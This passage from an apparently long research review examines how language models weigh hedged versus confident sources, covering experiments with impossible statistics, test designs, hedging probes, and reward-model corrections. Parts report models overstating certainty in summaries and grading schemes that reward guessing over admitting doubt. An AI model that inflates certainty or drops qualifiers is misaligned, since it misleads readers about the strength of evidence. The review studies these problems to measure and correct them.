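| Model | Index with impossible statistics | Index with valid statistics | Rise over a bare claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
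| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Bare claims had little influence, with an index of roughly 0 to 0.2. Describing a sound method raised the index most, and valid statistics raised it further. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones. For example, if a method alone gave an index of 0.40 and valid statistics raised it to 0.50, impossible statistics would raise it to about 0.47. Misplaced jargon had almost no effect, so technical language alone was not enough to sway the models.

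The results were similar when the researchers asked the models which source they'd rely on most instead of asking for a number. The models picked the analyst 7% to 36% of the time after a bare claim and 76% to 100% of the time after impossible statistics. So the models weren't just shifting their answers towards a precise-looking figure.

### Did the models miss the flaw or ignore it?

Pradhan and Goley argue that models can spot such statistics but don't do so when they combine sources. When given only the analyst's claim and asked for a statistical review, all six models identified the impossible retention interval at least 95% of the time. In the chat, the models questioned it in their written reasoning in only 12% to 29% of cases (GPT-5.4's reasoning wasn't available), and they often endorsed the analyst anyway.

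In one chat, the analyst estimated retention at 49%, with an interval of 48.97–49.03%, while the others averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but still gave the analyst significant weight and settled on 52–55%, which is an index of 0.8 to 0.9.

The case is weaker for the advertising scenario. The impossible statistic there was a *p*-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong by chance. The analyst had compared seven regions with the campaign to seven without. There are 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions equally, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reported 0.00003. The models caught this error no more than 23% of the time, even when they reviewed the claim on its own. Most of them probably accepted the figure because they couldn't detect the error.

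Another measure in the same experiment separates the scenarios. Pradhan and Goley calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, where 25% would mean equal weight. They averaged this share over chats in which the analyst had allies and chats in which the analyst had none.

| Scenario and model | Method alone | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
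| Retention, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Retention, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Retention, GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Disease, Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Disease, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Disease, GPT-5.4 | 61% | 69% | 76% |

In the retention scenario, these three models gave the analyst no more credit for the impossible interval than for no statistics at all. Pradhan and Goley propose this as the standard for a rational reader, although a stricter reader would also start to doubt the analyst's method. The models therefore did fairly well in the scenario with the most obvious flaw, which the overall figure of 74% doesn't show.

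The disease scenario is the best support for their argument. Its impossible statistic was a correlation of 0.97 between the analyst's estimates and other data, when errors in the measurements would keep any real correlation below about 0.75. Both Claude models in the table identified this flaw at least 96% of the time in isolation, yet in the chat they gave the analyst more weight with the impossible correlation than with a realistic one of 0.71. To a reader who doesn't check, 0.97 looks like a better result. (GPT-5.4 caught the flaw only 20% of the time in isolation, so it may not have recognized the problem.)

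### Modest details in the four-source test

The experiment wasn't designed to test hedging, but some of its claims were hedged and others weren't. In claims made without describing a method, the analyst got "around" 75% retention or estimated "about" 2.0% prevalence. The versions that described a method dropped "around" and "about", so part of their gain in influence could have come from removing the hedge. That part was probably small, because the versions with misplaced jargon dropped the same words and gained little influence.

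An analyst who gives a confidence interval of 72–78% admits that the true figure could be three points higher or lower. This admission didn't reduce the analyst's influence. On retention, where the interval was the only statistic the analyst added, it raised the analyst's share with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 44% to 66%. People reading official statistics similarly kept most of their trust in a number that came with a range, though van der Bles and colleagues found no gain in trust. The models may have treated the interval as a sign of competence. A fair reader could do the same, since an analyst who can calculate a margin of error has probably done some real analysis.

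Pradhan and Goley also tested another kind of admission by having a source disclose a conflict of interest in half of the chats. Overall, disclosure raised the index by 0.018, compared with 0.445 for replacing a bare claim with a method and valid statistics. Even when nobody agreed with the analyst, disclosure added only 0.056. At face value, these results suggest that the models neither penalized nor noticeably rewarded sources for disclosing conflicts.

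But many of the disclosures were too mild to show much. On retention, the analyst added "Same model I built when I sourced them", which only hints at a personal stake in the company. In the disease scenario, two of the analyst's disclosures were that the model had correctly predicted an earlier surge and that the analyst had presented it at a conference. Those are credentials, so they might have canceled out any penalty for the real conflicts. A proper test would have the analyst say something like "I own shares in this company."

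The senior colleague's messages leave a similar gap. Every estimate from this source came with "probably around", often after "my read" or "my gut", and the researchers never tested a version without the hedge. They did vary the colleague's apparent seniority, which barely changed the index.

The experiment also provides some evidence about which stage of training leads models to favor sources that describe a method. Pradhan and Goley tested OLMo 3 at four stages of its later training. After it had learned from example answers, describing a method with valid statistics already raised the index by 0.61. The increase was 0.50 after preference training, then 0.61 and 0.67 after further training on tasks with checkable answers. Preference training therefore didn't create this effect and seems to have temporarily reduced it. Pradhan and Goley suggest that pretraining is responsible. In published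 text, the language of careful analysis usually accompanies better sources, while impossible statistics are too rare for a model to learn to check for them.

### Well-known names and repeated claims

Search results usually show where a document came from, which a model can use to judge the document's reliability before processing any hedges. That could help a careful source with a good record, if models can identify reliable sources.

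Language models don't seem to use this knowledge well. *Information Discernment* (Ashkinaze et al., 2026) tested whether models change their beliefs more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones, and found them close to chance. On the researchers' measure, belief changes tracked a source's popularity (0.07) more than its reliability (0.03). Popularity is of some use as a guide, because a well-known outlet often has more to lose from a mistake. But a model that relies on it will give too little weight to a small, careful publication, however it words its claims.

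Models can do better when someone asks them to rate an outlet. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru et al., 2025) compared six models' ratings of news outlets with those of expert organizations and found that they broadly agreed. But the models seemed to use different criteria from people, and the researchers warn that models tend to confuse how a text is written with how reliable it is. If so, a model that rates a famous outlet correctly could still misjudge an unknown one with polished prose.

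A model that rates a passage highly won't necessarily rely on it, either. Wan and colleagues had models rate the credibility of individual passages from one to five and found little relationship between the ratings and the passages' win rates. A developer who wants to know whether a search tool relies on hedged pages would therefore have to look at the answers it gives, because asking the model to rate the pages would reveal little.

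According to Jhang's summary, Schuster and colleagues (2026) gave models two conflicting documents, each labeled with its source. The models preferred institutions to individuals and social media accounts, but that preference reversed when the less credible source's claim appeared several times.

Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the repeated claims come from independent sources. Suppose that on some kind of yes-or-no question, an institution is right 85% of the time and an individual is right 60% of the time. The institution's answer adds 1.73 to the log-odds in its favor, and an individual's adds 0.41. If five independent individuals all disagreed with the institution, they would add 2.03 for the other answer, so it would be correct to side with them. Five copies of one individual's post still add only 0.41. A model that counts each copy separately will favor the individual's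 answer by about 0.3 in log-odds, when it should favor the institution's by about 1.3.

Web searches often return copies of the same story, because websites republish one another's work. A copy can easily drop a "may" that appeared in the original report, so the model might read one hedged version and four unhedged ones, all based on a single piece of evidence.

### Careful sources in a fact-check

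These results suggest that a careful source risks being discounted when its care shows only in cautious phrases. For example, a county health department might write, "Our data suggest that prevalence may be around 2%," while a misleading website says that prevalence is 10.5%, describes a model that combines wastewater samples with hospital visits, and reports a correlation of 0.97. The department may have done better work, but the reader can't see any of it. Based on the four-source experiment, a language model would probably favor the website, and might do so even if it would reject the correlation in a separate review.

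The model wouldn't necessarily be penalizing the words "suggest" and "may". It has seen a bare claim from one source and an apparently sound method from the other, and someone who can't investigate further has good reason to prefer the second. The error is in crediting a correlation that couldn't be real. (Instructions to check the statistics made some models more suspicious of the valid ones too.)

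The same experiment suggests that the department could remedy this by describing its samples, method and margin of error. It wouldn't have to hide its doubts, since a margin of error also expresses doubt. A website can fake these details, but an honest source that omits them is at a disadvantage against one that invents them. We don't know how much a hedge would still hurt a claim presented this way, because Pradhan and Goley never added "may" to a claim with a full method. The AI reviewers marked down cautious papers even though they could read the full methods and results, so a good description of the method may not remove the penalty entirely.

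Fact-checking can also go wrong when a model gives a hedge too little weight. About half of DRUID's passages didn't contain enough evidence to settle the claim. One of the aspartame passages that Wan and colleagues collected quotes a biologist who says that animal studies provide strong evidence of a cancer risk, but that solid confirmation in humans had been lacking until a new study appeared. A system that ignores the second point would overstate how long and how firmly the evidence had pointed to a risk in people. Wan's models had to answer "yes" or "no", so they couldn't report that evidence was suggestive but incomplete. A fact-checking system with an "undecided" verdict can take the hedge into account, but only if the model treats it as part of the evidence rather than a flaw in the source.

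## How to test for an unfair discount

Most experiments so far don't provide enough evidence to call a discount unfair. Few establish how often the source is right when it hedges, and many record a grade or a choice of answer instead of how strongly the model believes the claim. A better experiment would give the model a source with a known record of accuracy, change only how the source speaks, and compare how far the model's belief drops with how far the record justifies it dropping.

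### Four ways of speaking, three track records

The caretaker with the leaking valve can serve as the source again. The model reads a log of the caretaker's past reports and what turned out to be true. It then reads a new report that is plain, hedged ("I think"), limited ("I couldn't test the lower valve under pressure") or self-deprecating ("I'm no plumber"). Each style appears with each of three records:

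- With no log, the experiment can show whether the model discounts a modest report, but not whether the discount is fair.
- With a good log, the caretaker is usually right, though less often when hedging. The fair discount follows from the log.
- With a poor log, the caretaker is right half the time on two-way questions, hedged or not. These reports are worthless, so a fair reader ignores them all. A model that still believes the plain ones more is responding to tone alone.

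The log has to include past reports in the same style as the new one, because a log of plain reports can't show how accurate the caretaker is after saying "I'm no plumber".

When a source states a limitation, researchers should ask an extra question. If a report says that the upper valve leaks but the lower valve was not tested, they should ask both whether the upper valve leaks and whether it is the only leak, because the missing test mainly casts doubt on the second claim.

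Testers should also check that the model uses the source's track record at all. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The wrong answers swayed Gemma 1.3% of the time when the stated accuracy was 20% and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%, but Qwen's rate stayed between 26% and 28%. If a model ignores the record as Qwen did, comparing good and poor logs won't show how it treats hedging. A week-by-week log may work better than a bare percentage. All six models in Guan's village experiment used such a log, and they believed new river forecasts 15.5 to 41.1 points more when the forecasts came from the better forecaster.

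### Measuring belief before and after

The researchers ask the model how likely the claim is to be true, once without the report and once with it. Jhang asked such questions in separate calls, which keeps a model from sticking to its earlier number.

Converting the answers to log-odds causes problems at or near 0% and 100%. Models often give exactly those answers, for which log-odds are infinite, and rounding matters a lot for answers close to them. Going from 99% to 99.9% is a change of less than one percentage point, but it adds 2.3 to the log-odds.

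Jhang asked for five estimates with weights and averaged them, which cut the share of answers at 0% or 100% by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points in the 15 set-ups. But in some set-ups the averages also responded less to evidence, by up to 13.7 points, so this method could hide part of a real discount. In one check, Guan instead treated every answer below 2% as 2% and every answer above 98% as 98%, which keeps log-odds between about −3.9 and 3.9. Choosing claims to which the model assigns a probability near 50% also helps avoid extreme answers.

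### A hedged claim next to a plain one

The decisive test for a source discount uses two unrelated claims. One version of the caretaker's report reads, "The leak is in the upper valve. The boiler pressure is normal." The other reads, "I think the leak is in the upper valve. The boiler pressure is normal."

Belief about the boiler should fall only if the log shows that the caretaker's plain statements are less accurate in reports that also contain a hedge.

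Belief in the boiler statement could fall for reasons other than distrust of the caretaker. The model might read "I think" as covering both sentences, so the boiler statement should come first in half the trials. Or the hedge might make the model more cautious about everything it reads. To check this, researchers can have someone else make the boiler statement. If belief drops just as much, the model isn't distrusting the caretaker in particular.

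The same test works for self-deprecation if the claims cover different subjects. If the caretaker says "I'm no plumber," that might be a reason to doubt what they say about boiler pressure, but not what they say about whether the back door was locked.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The log has 27 past reports, each with two statements. In nine reports the caretaker made both statements plainly, and 17 of those 18 statements were right. In the other 18 reports the caretaker hedged one statement and made the other plainly. In those reports, 13 of the 18 hedged statements and 17 of the 18 plain ones were right.

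Eighteen statements are too few for the raw percentages to be reliable. A reader who starts with no idea of the caretaker's accuracy should estimate it as (number right + 1)/(total + 2). This gives 18/20, or 90%, for plain statements in both kinds of report, and 14/20, or 70%, for hedged ones. By the formula for the fair discount, the discount should be 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35 for the valve claim and zero for the boiler claim.

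The table shows the model's beliefs, with log-odds in brackets.

| | Valve claim | Boiler claim |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 40% (−0.41) | 60% (0.41) |
| After a report with no hedge | 84% (1.66) | 92% (2.44) |
| After a report that hedges the valve claim | 45% (−0.20) | 88% (1.99) |
| Model's discount | 1.86 | 0.45 |
| Fair discount | 1.35 | 0 |
| Excess | 0.51 | 0.45 |

The model has discounted the valve claim too much. A fair reader who started at 40% would have reached 61% after the hedged report. All of the four-point drop on the boiler claim is excess too. If only 15 of the 18 plain statements in the hedged reports had been right, their estimated accuracy would be 80% and the fair source discount would be 0.81. The same drop on the boiler claim would then be too small.

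Some models respond weakly to every source, which can distort the comparison. Suppose a model moves half as far as it should after any report, by 1.10 after a plain report and 0.42 after a hedged one. Its discount is about 0.67, half the fair one, even though it weighs plain and hedged reports in the right proportion.

Researchers should therefore also compare the two movements as a ratio. For this caretaker, a hedged report should move belief 39% as far as a plain one. The belief of the model in the table moved by 0.20 after the hedged report and 2.06 after the plain one, a ratio of only 10%.

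### Controls

Adding "I think" makes a sentence longer, so the plain version should get a neutral phrase of similar length, such as "this morning". Researchers usually have a language model rewrite longer texts, and the model may also fix typos or change the tone.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this in tests of reward models by rewriting each text twice. To test hedging, a researcher would have the rewriter add hedges to a plain text, then remove them from the result, and would compare the two rewrites, leaving out the original. Both rewrites have gone through the rewriter, so the unintended changes it makes tend to cancel out.

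The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes whether it adds or removes hedges. If it drops a detail only when it adds hedges, the comparison is still biased. People should therefore read a sample of the pairs and check whether the versions differ in anything besides certainty.

Harmless changes of wording can also affect a model's answers. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the same coin tosses in four ways and asked models how many of the next 100 would land heads. Between wordings, the answers differed by an average of 0.7 heads for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.1 for Qwen3-8B. A test therefore needs several phrasings of each style of speaking, and the effect of hedging should be larger than the differences between phrasings of the same style.

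The number of hedges should be realistic. Arnell's job candidates used 20 to 22 hedges per 1,000 words, so a test using speech might range from a single hedge to about that rate. A test using research papers would need a lower range.

A human comparison group should read the same logs and reports as the model. The choice of people matters. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), people and models rated the credibility of findings stated either as general truths or in the past tense. Laypeople rated the general statements more credible than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them higher still. The gap between models and people would look larger if the comparison group were psychologists rather than laypeople. A model's discount could also match people's and still be unfair, since people can misread the log too.

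Repeated runs reduce the randomness in a model's answers to one scenario, but they can't replace new scenarios. So Guan averaged repeated answers and calculated the uncertainty of one key comparison from the eight pairs of claims. If the excess discount had a standard deviation of 1 across scenarios, testing 100 scenarios could estimate the average to within about 0.2. Researchers should also test several versions of each model, because AI reviewers have changed a lot from one release to the next.

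### The nearest existing tests

Two studies from November 2026 contain large parts of this design. Guan's study resembles the two-claim test because it uses river forecasters with known records and measures how much models believe their claims on other subjects. The forecasters don't hedge, but they explain their skill in different ways. The table shows how many points more the models believed a claim about a natural cause, such as the origin of a fever, when it came from the better forecaster. The columns show how that forecaster explained the river forecasts.

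| Model | No explanation | Reads a marked post | Has an intuitive sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 19.2 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.3 | 23.2 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.2 | 26.0 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.3 | −2.2 | −0.3 |

Llama hardly applied the record to other subjects. The other four models trusted the forecaster more when no explanation was given than when the forecaster cited intuition, so a source could lose some trust by being open about an unimpressive method.

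But the marked post also reduced the advantage in three of those four models. Perhaps an explanation about only the river makes the forecaster's skill seem narrower, which would be a fair reason to trust the forecaster less about fevers. We can't calculate a fair discount here because the task never includes the true causes. The intuition results also come from only one answer per prompt.

Li and colleagues do have an exact standard of fairness. Their models read that a source had been accurate on 95% or 55% of earlier tasks, and that it now gave some probability that a coin would land heads. Suppose the source says 75%. If it is right with probability r and otherwise uninformative, a fair reader's estimate is

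r × 75% + (1 − r) × 50%

or about 74% with the reliable source and 64% with the unreliable one. For every point the source raises its figure, the fair estimate rises by 0.95 or 0.55 points. The table compares this with three of the models.

| | Change per point, reliable source | Change per point, unreliable source |
|---|---|---|
| Fair reader | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.88 | 0.74 |
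| Gemma-3-27B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three relied too much on the unreliable source. This supports the earlier evidence that models can under-react to information about a source.

A fair reader would also abandon the source if later evidence contradicted it. If the reliable source puts the chance of heads at 75% and only 4 of the next 16 tosses land heads, the probability that the source was right falls from 95% to about 1%. Of the six models that Li and colleagues ran on their own computers, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the unreliable source at the start and dropped its figure when later tosses contradicted it.

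A hedge might leave the model's first estimate unchanged but make it drop the claim sooner when contrary evidence appears. Researchers could test for this in the caretaker experiment by adding the same contrary evidence after plain and hedged reports.

How the question was phrased also made a big difference. Qwen3-32B treated the source's figure as worth about 77 tosses when Li and colleagues asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100, but only 5.5 when they asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. The two questions have the same correct answer, so a test of hedging should use more than one phrasing.

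In half of its reports, the source added that the estimate came from its own observations, but didn't say how many it had made or what the results were. This is similar to stating a limitation, but it also assures the model that there is some evidence, so its effect wouldn't show how the model responds to an admission of weakness alone.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether language models believe a source less when it deprecates itself. The closest is *Who Endorsed It?*, in which wrong endorsements lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 35.6 percentage points, depending on the rank the experimenters assigned to the endorser. A direct test could compare a caretaker who says "I'm no plumber" with one whom the narrator describes as untrained in plumbing. The narrator's description establishes a fact, whereas the first caretaker might just be modest. If the log showed equal accuracy with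 and without the remark, the fair discount for it would be zero.

### Checking whether training created the discount

Researchers can look for the source of an unfair discount by running the same test on an open model after each stage of training. If the unfair discount is already present after pretraining, it probably came from the pretraining text. If it appears only after preference training, the raters are a plausible cause. A stronger test would be to train two copies of the model, one on the original ratings and one on ratings adjusted so that equally good plain and hedged answers win equally often.

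Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) made part of this comparison in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. They told 16 models false facts, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 styles. Saying that something "might be" true was among the least persuasive styles. Models trained to follow instructions generally accepted fewer false claims than their pretrained versions, and in three pairs of models the gap was largest for claims that expressed certainty or doubt.

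However, that category includes both "definitely" and "might", so the gap doesn't show that later training increased the discount for hedges. Du and colleagues also used only claims that contradicted facts the models knew, so the models were right to reject them whatever the wording.

Testing a pretrained model by having it continue a text and a later version by asking it questions could create a false difference between them. Li and colleagues measured how closely Llama-3.1-8B followed two kinds of evidence, where 1 means fully and 0 means not at all. When the model predicted the next toss as a continuation of the text, it followed a record of 64 tosses at 0.74 and a source's stated probability at 0.01. When it gave an estimate, it followed the record at 0.02 and the source at 0.99. Researchers who tested a pretrained model through its predictions and a later version through its estimates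 could conclude that training had made the model follow sources more closely, even if nothing had changed.

### What a probe for hedging can add

A *linear probe* is a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, h, for each word or piece of a word. To build a probe for hedging, Fein and colleagues gave reward models the same answers with and without a hedge. They subtracted the average list for the plain answers from the average for the hedged ones, then scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction, p. The probe's score, p·h, is found by multiplying h and p number by number and adding up the products. A higher score means the activity more strongly resembles that of a hedged answer.

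If a model shows no discount, a probe can help explain why by indicating whether the hedge registered in the model's activity. Researchers can also remove the signal by replacing h with h − (p·h)p. In the two-claim test, they could do this while the model reads the valve statement. If the model's belief about the boiler then recovered, and removing a random direction had no such effect, the signal probably contributed to the source discount.

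A probe can't show whether a discount is fair, because fairness depends on the source's accuracy. A probe can also pick up anything that correlates with its label, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out. If the hedged examples are longer, for instance, the probe might partly measure length.

A good detector also doesn't necessarily identify what changes the model's behavior. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer (a stage of the model's processing), the directions that changed behavior best were closer to the difference between averages than the directions that detected the concept best.

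Suppose hedged and plain texts differ by one unit on average in each of two internal features, "doubt" and "informality". Within each group of texts, the two features vary independently, with a variance of 4 for doubt and 0.25 for informality. The best detector divides each feature's difference by its variance, which gives doubt a weight of 0.25 and informality a weight of 4, so it detects hedged texts almost entirely by their informality.

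If the model's belief depends on doubt, pushing its activity along this detector's direction will hardly affect the belief. Researchers who try only that could wrongly conclude that hedging doesn't affect the model.

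## Effects on honest sources and attempted corrections

A source that loses trust by admitting doubt can avoid the loss by not mentioning the doubt. Suppose the caretaker hedges half of all reports, and is right in 90% of the plain ones and 60% of the hedged ones. If saying "I think" makes readers trust the caretaker less and the caretaker stops saying it, every report sounds equally certain and 75% of them are right. Even a reader who knows that figure can't tell which reports are more reliable, so those reports get less trust than they deserve.

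### Why sources hide their doubts

Some researchers say they already hold back in this way. *REAL ML* draws on interviews and a survey with 30 researchers, mostly in machine learning, and over half of them mentioned the fear that disclosing limitations would make rejection more likely. One disclosed only a few limitations to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Another stopped at three or four per paper, partly for the same reason. A third left out limitations that could harm society because other papers didn't mention them.

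Readers lose useful information as a result. One participant often wished other researchers had reported their failed experiments, which would have shown what not to try.

These fears are about human reviewers and come from people who mostly volunteered through social media, so they don't show how often reviewers punish candor. The deletion test with recent AI reviewers found no detectable penalty for stated limitations. But fear of rejection can keep authors from stating limitations even if reviewers wouldn't penalize them.

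The way developers grade AI systems can reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten influential evaluations and found that only one gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

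A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. With t set to 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it does better to abstain.

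### Qualifiers that disappear in summaries

A source can also state its doubts and have an AI summary remove them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of three things:

- It dropped the quantity or group studied, as in "the drug is effective".
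- It put a past result in the present tense.
- It turned a finding into a recommendation.

In one case, a trial found that a diabetes drug controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug an effective and safe treatment option.

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion after each model summarized them. Only 20 of the originals did.

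| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |

Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, though not for Claude 3.5. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals. This is weak support for recommending Claude 3.7, which did better than ChatGPT-4.5 by only one summary, even though ChatGPT-4.5's summaries did differ significantly from the originals.

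Human experts were better at avoiding broad conclusions. On 100 full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by three GPT and DeepSeek models as in summaries specialists wrote for a medical newsletter.

A summary can draw too broad a conclusion and still keep its hedge, for example by saying that a drug "may" help everyone. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured certainty directly in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and a sixth model judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. Even when the task was only to paraphrase a scientific finding, 37.5% to 64% of the rewrites changed the level of certainty. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it.

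Some of that imbalance may come from the choice of sentences, because the researchers picked half of the radiology sentences for containing words such as "suggests", which leave more room for certainty to rise than to fall. Still, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, so text that passes through several AI tools could become more certain at each step.

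*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that shortening the transcripts tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal ones became relatively more prominent. A fact-checking tool given only the shortened version might miss that a speaker was unsure.

No setting reliably prevents this. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a broad conclusion when they set the models' randomness to zero instead of a typical level. But Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely next word, which amounts to the same setting, made changes in certainty more common. The two teams measured different things, so they could both be right. Prompts designed to preserve certainty helped in Belem's experiment but didn't eliminate the problem.

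### Whether AI search favors assertive pages

There seems to be no published test comparing how a live AI search engine uses hedged and assertive versions of the same page. The closest evidence is Wan's experiment, in which rewriting web passages to sound extremely confident didn't increase their influence on older models.

Research on which pages AI search engines cite has mostly examined features other than hedging. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) lists preferences for comprehensive coverage, claims with credible citations and a neutral tone, but a page with a neutral tone may contain many hedges or none. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) summarizes audits which found that news citations concentrate on a few outlets and that the engines prefer third-party coverage to a brand's own pages. Website owners who remove hedges to be cited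 more often are therefore guessing that it will help.

### Three corrections for interview scores

Kharchenko and colleagues tried to shrink the gap between hedged and confident interview answers in three ways:

1. They told the model to give equally strong answers the same rating, whether hedged or direct.
2. They kept that instruction, added three pairs of answers that should score the same, and had the model explain its reasoning.
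3. They trained the model to respond to both versions in the same way.

The table shows the gap in ratings. Two models were too large for the researchers to train.

| Model | No correction | Instruction | With examples and reasoning | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 0.605 | 0.630 | 0.550 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.390 | 0.220 | 0.290 | 0.029 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.645 | 0.585 | 0.725 | 0.245 |
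| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.635 | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.300 | 1.115 | 0.955 | – |
| OLMoE | 0.640 | 0.715 | 0.160 | 0.615 |
| Phi-4 | 0.530 | 0.365 | 0.295 | 0.205 |

The instruction alone slightly widened the gap for Command R+ and OLMoE. Adding examples and reasoning nearly closed it for OLMoE but made it wider than the original for Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B. Training worked best on average, although it barely changed OLMoE's gap. The reported 66% reduction from training compares an average over five models with one over seven. For the same five models, the average gap fell 59%, from 0.551 to 0.228.

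A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean fairer ratings. One example pair equates "I know how to use Python and SQL" with "I'm fairly comfortable using Python and SQL". Another equates learning about a company's expansion with believing one "saw something about" it. The second candidate in each pair claims less, so a model that follows these examples ignores some real information.

The training method has a more basic problem. It minimizes a total made up of four parts:

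- the squared difference between the two scores
- the difference between the model's probabilities for each possible rating
- the difference in its internal activity
- a small charge for high scores, equal to 0.01 times the sum of the two squared scores

None of these parts rewards an accurate rating. A model that gave every answer a 1 would have a total of 0.02, while one that correctly gave two excellent answers a 5 would have at least 0.5. The results for the gap can't show whether the trained models could still tell good candidates from bad ones.

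### Removing the hedge signal from a reward model

Fein and colleagues used their probe for hedging to correct reward models without retraining them. Just before a model scored an answer, they removed the part of its internal activity that lies along the probe's direction, which separates hedged answers from plain ones. The model then computed the score from the rest.

If a hedge changed the activity only along that direction, the plain and hedged versions would now get the same score. The table shows results averaged over four sets of questions. A negative loss means accuracy was higher when the right answer was hedged.

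| Reward model | Accuracy lost through the hedge, before | After | Preferred hedged wrong answer to plain wrong one, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older) | 9.4 points | −3.6 | 34% | 46% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 | 5% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 | 13% | 64% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 | 26% | 70% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 | 5% | 60% |

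The edit almost eliminated the accuracy loss, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. It also made the reward models' preference for unhedged answers depend much more on whether they had ranked the right answer first. Before the edit, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a right answer higher without the hedge about 98% of the time when it had ranked that answer first and 94% of the time when it hadn't. After the edit, those rates fell to 65% and 39%.

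But 65% is too low, since an answer that the model can recognize as correct should score at least as well without a hedge as with one. Across the five models and four question sets, the edited models scored the hedged version of such an answer higher 24% to 45% of the time. A language model trained on those scores could learn to hedge answers it reliably gets right.

The effect of the edit also depends on its strength and on the model. In a separate test, the researchers removed the signals for low, medium and high confidence labels. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, full removal raised the correlation between the label the model favored and its own correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. Subtracting one and a half times the signal, which reverses it instead of deleting it, lowered the correlation to 0.01. For Skywork-Llama-8B, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13.

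### Rewarding confidence only when the answer is good

A reward model can learn to favor high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Leng, Huang and colleagues tried two ways to do this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), both of which use a human preference or a reward score as a stand-in for correctness.

In the first, they attached random high and low confidence scores to answers that raters had chosen or rejected. They then trained the reward model to score a chosen answer higher when its stated confidence was high, and a rejected answer higher when its stated confidence was low.

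The second method leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence, s, from an answer, scores what remains as r, and compares r with a running average, a. The final reward is:

reward = r + 2 × (r − a) × (s − 0.5)

If the average is 1.0, an answer that scores 1.5 earns 1.9 when the model's stated confidence is 90% and 1.1 when it is 10%. An answer that scores 0.5 earns 0.1 at 90% and 0.9 at 10%.

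The table shows how far Llama3-8B's stated confidence was from its accuracy when it answered without writing out its reasoning. The measure groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps across the groups.

| Questions | Ordinary preference training | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 17.3 points | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 42.5 points | 39.9 | 34.9 |
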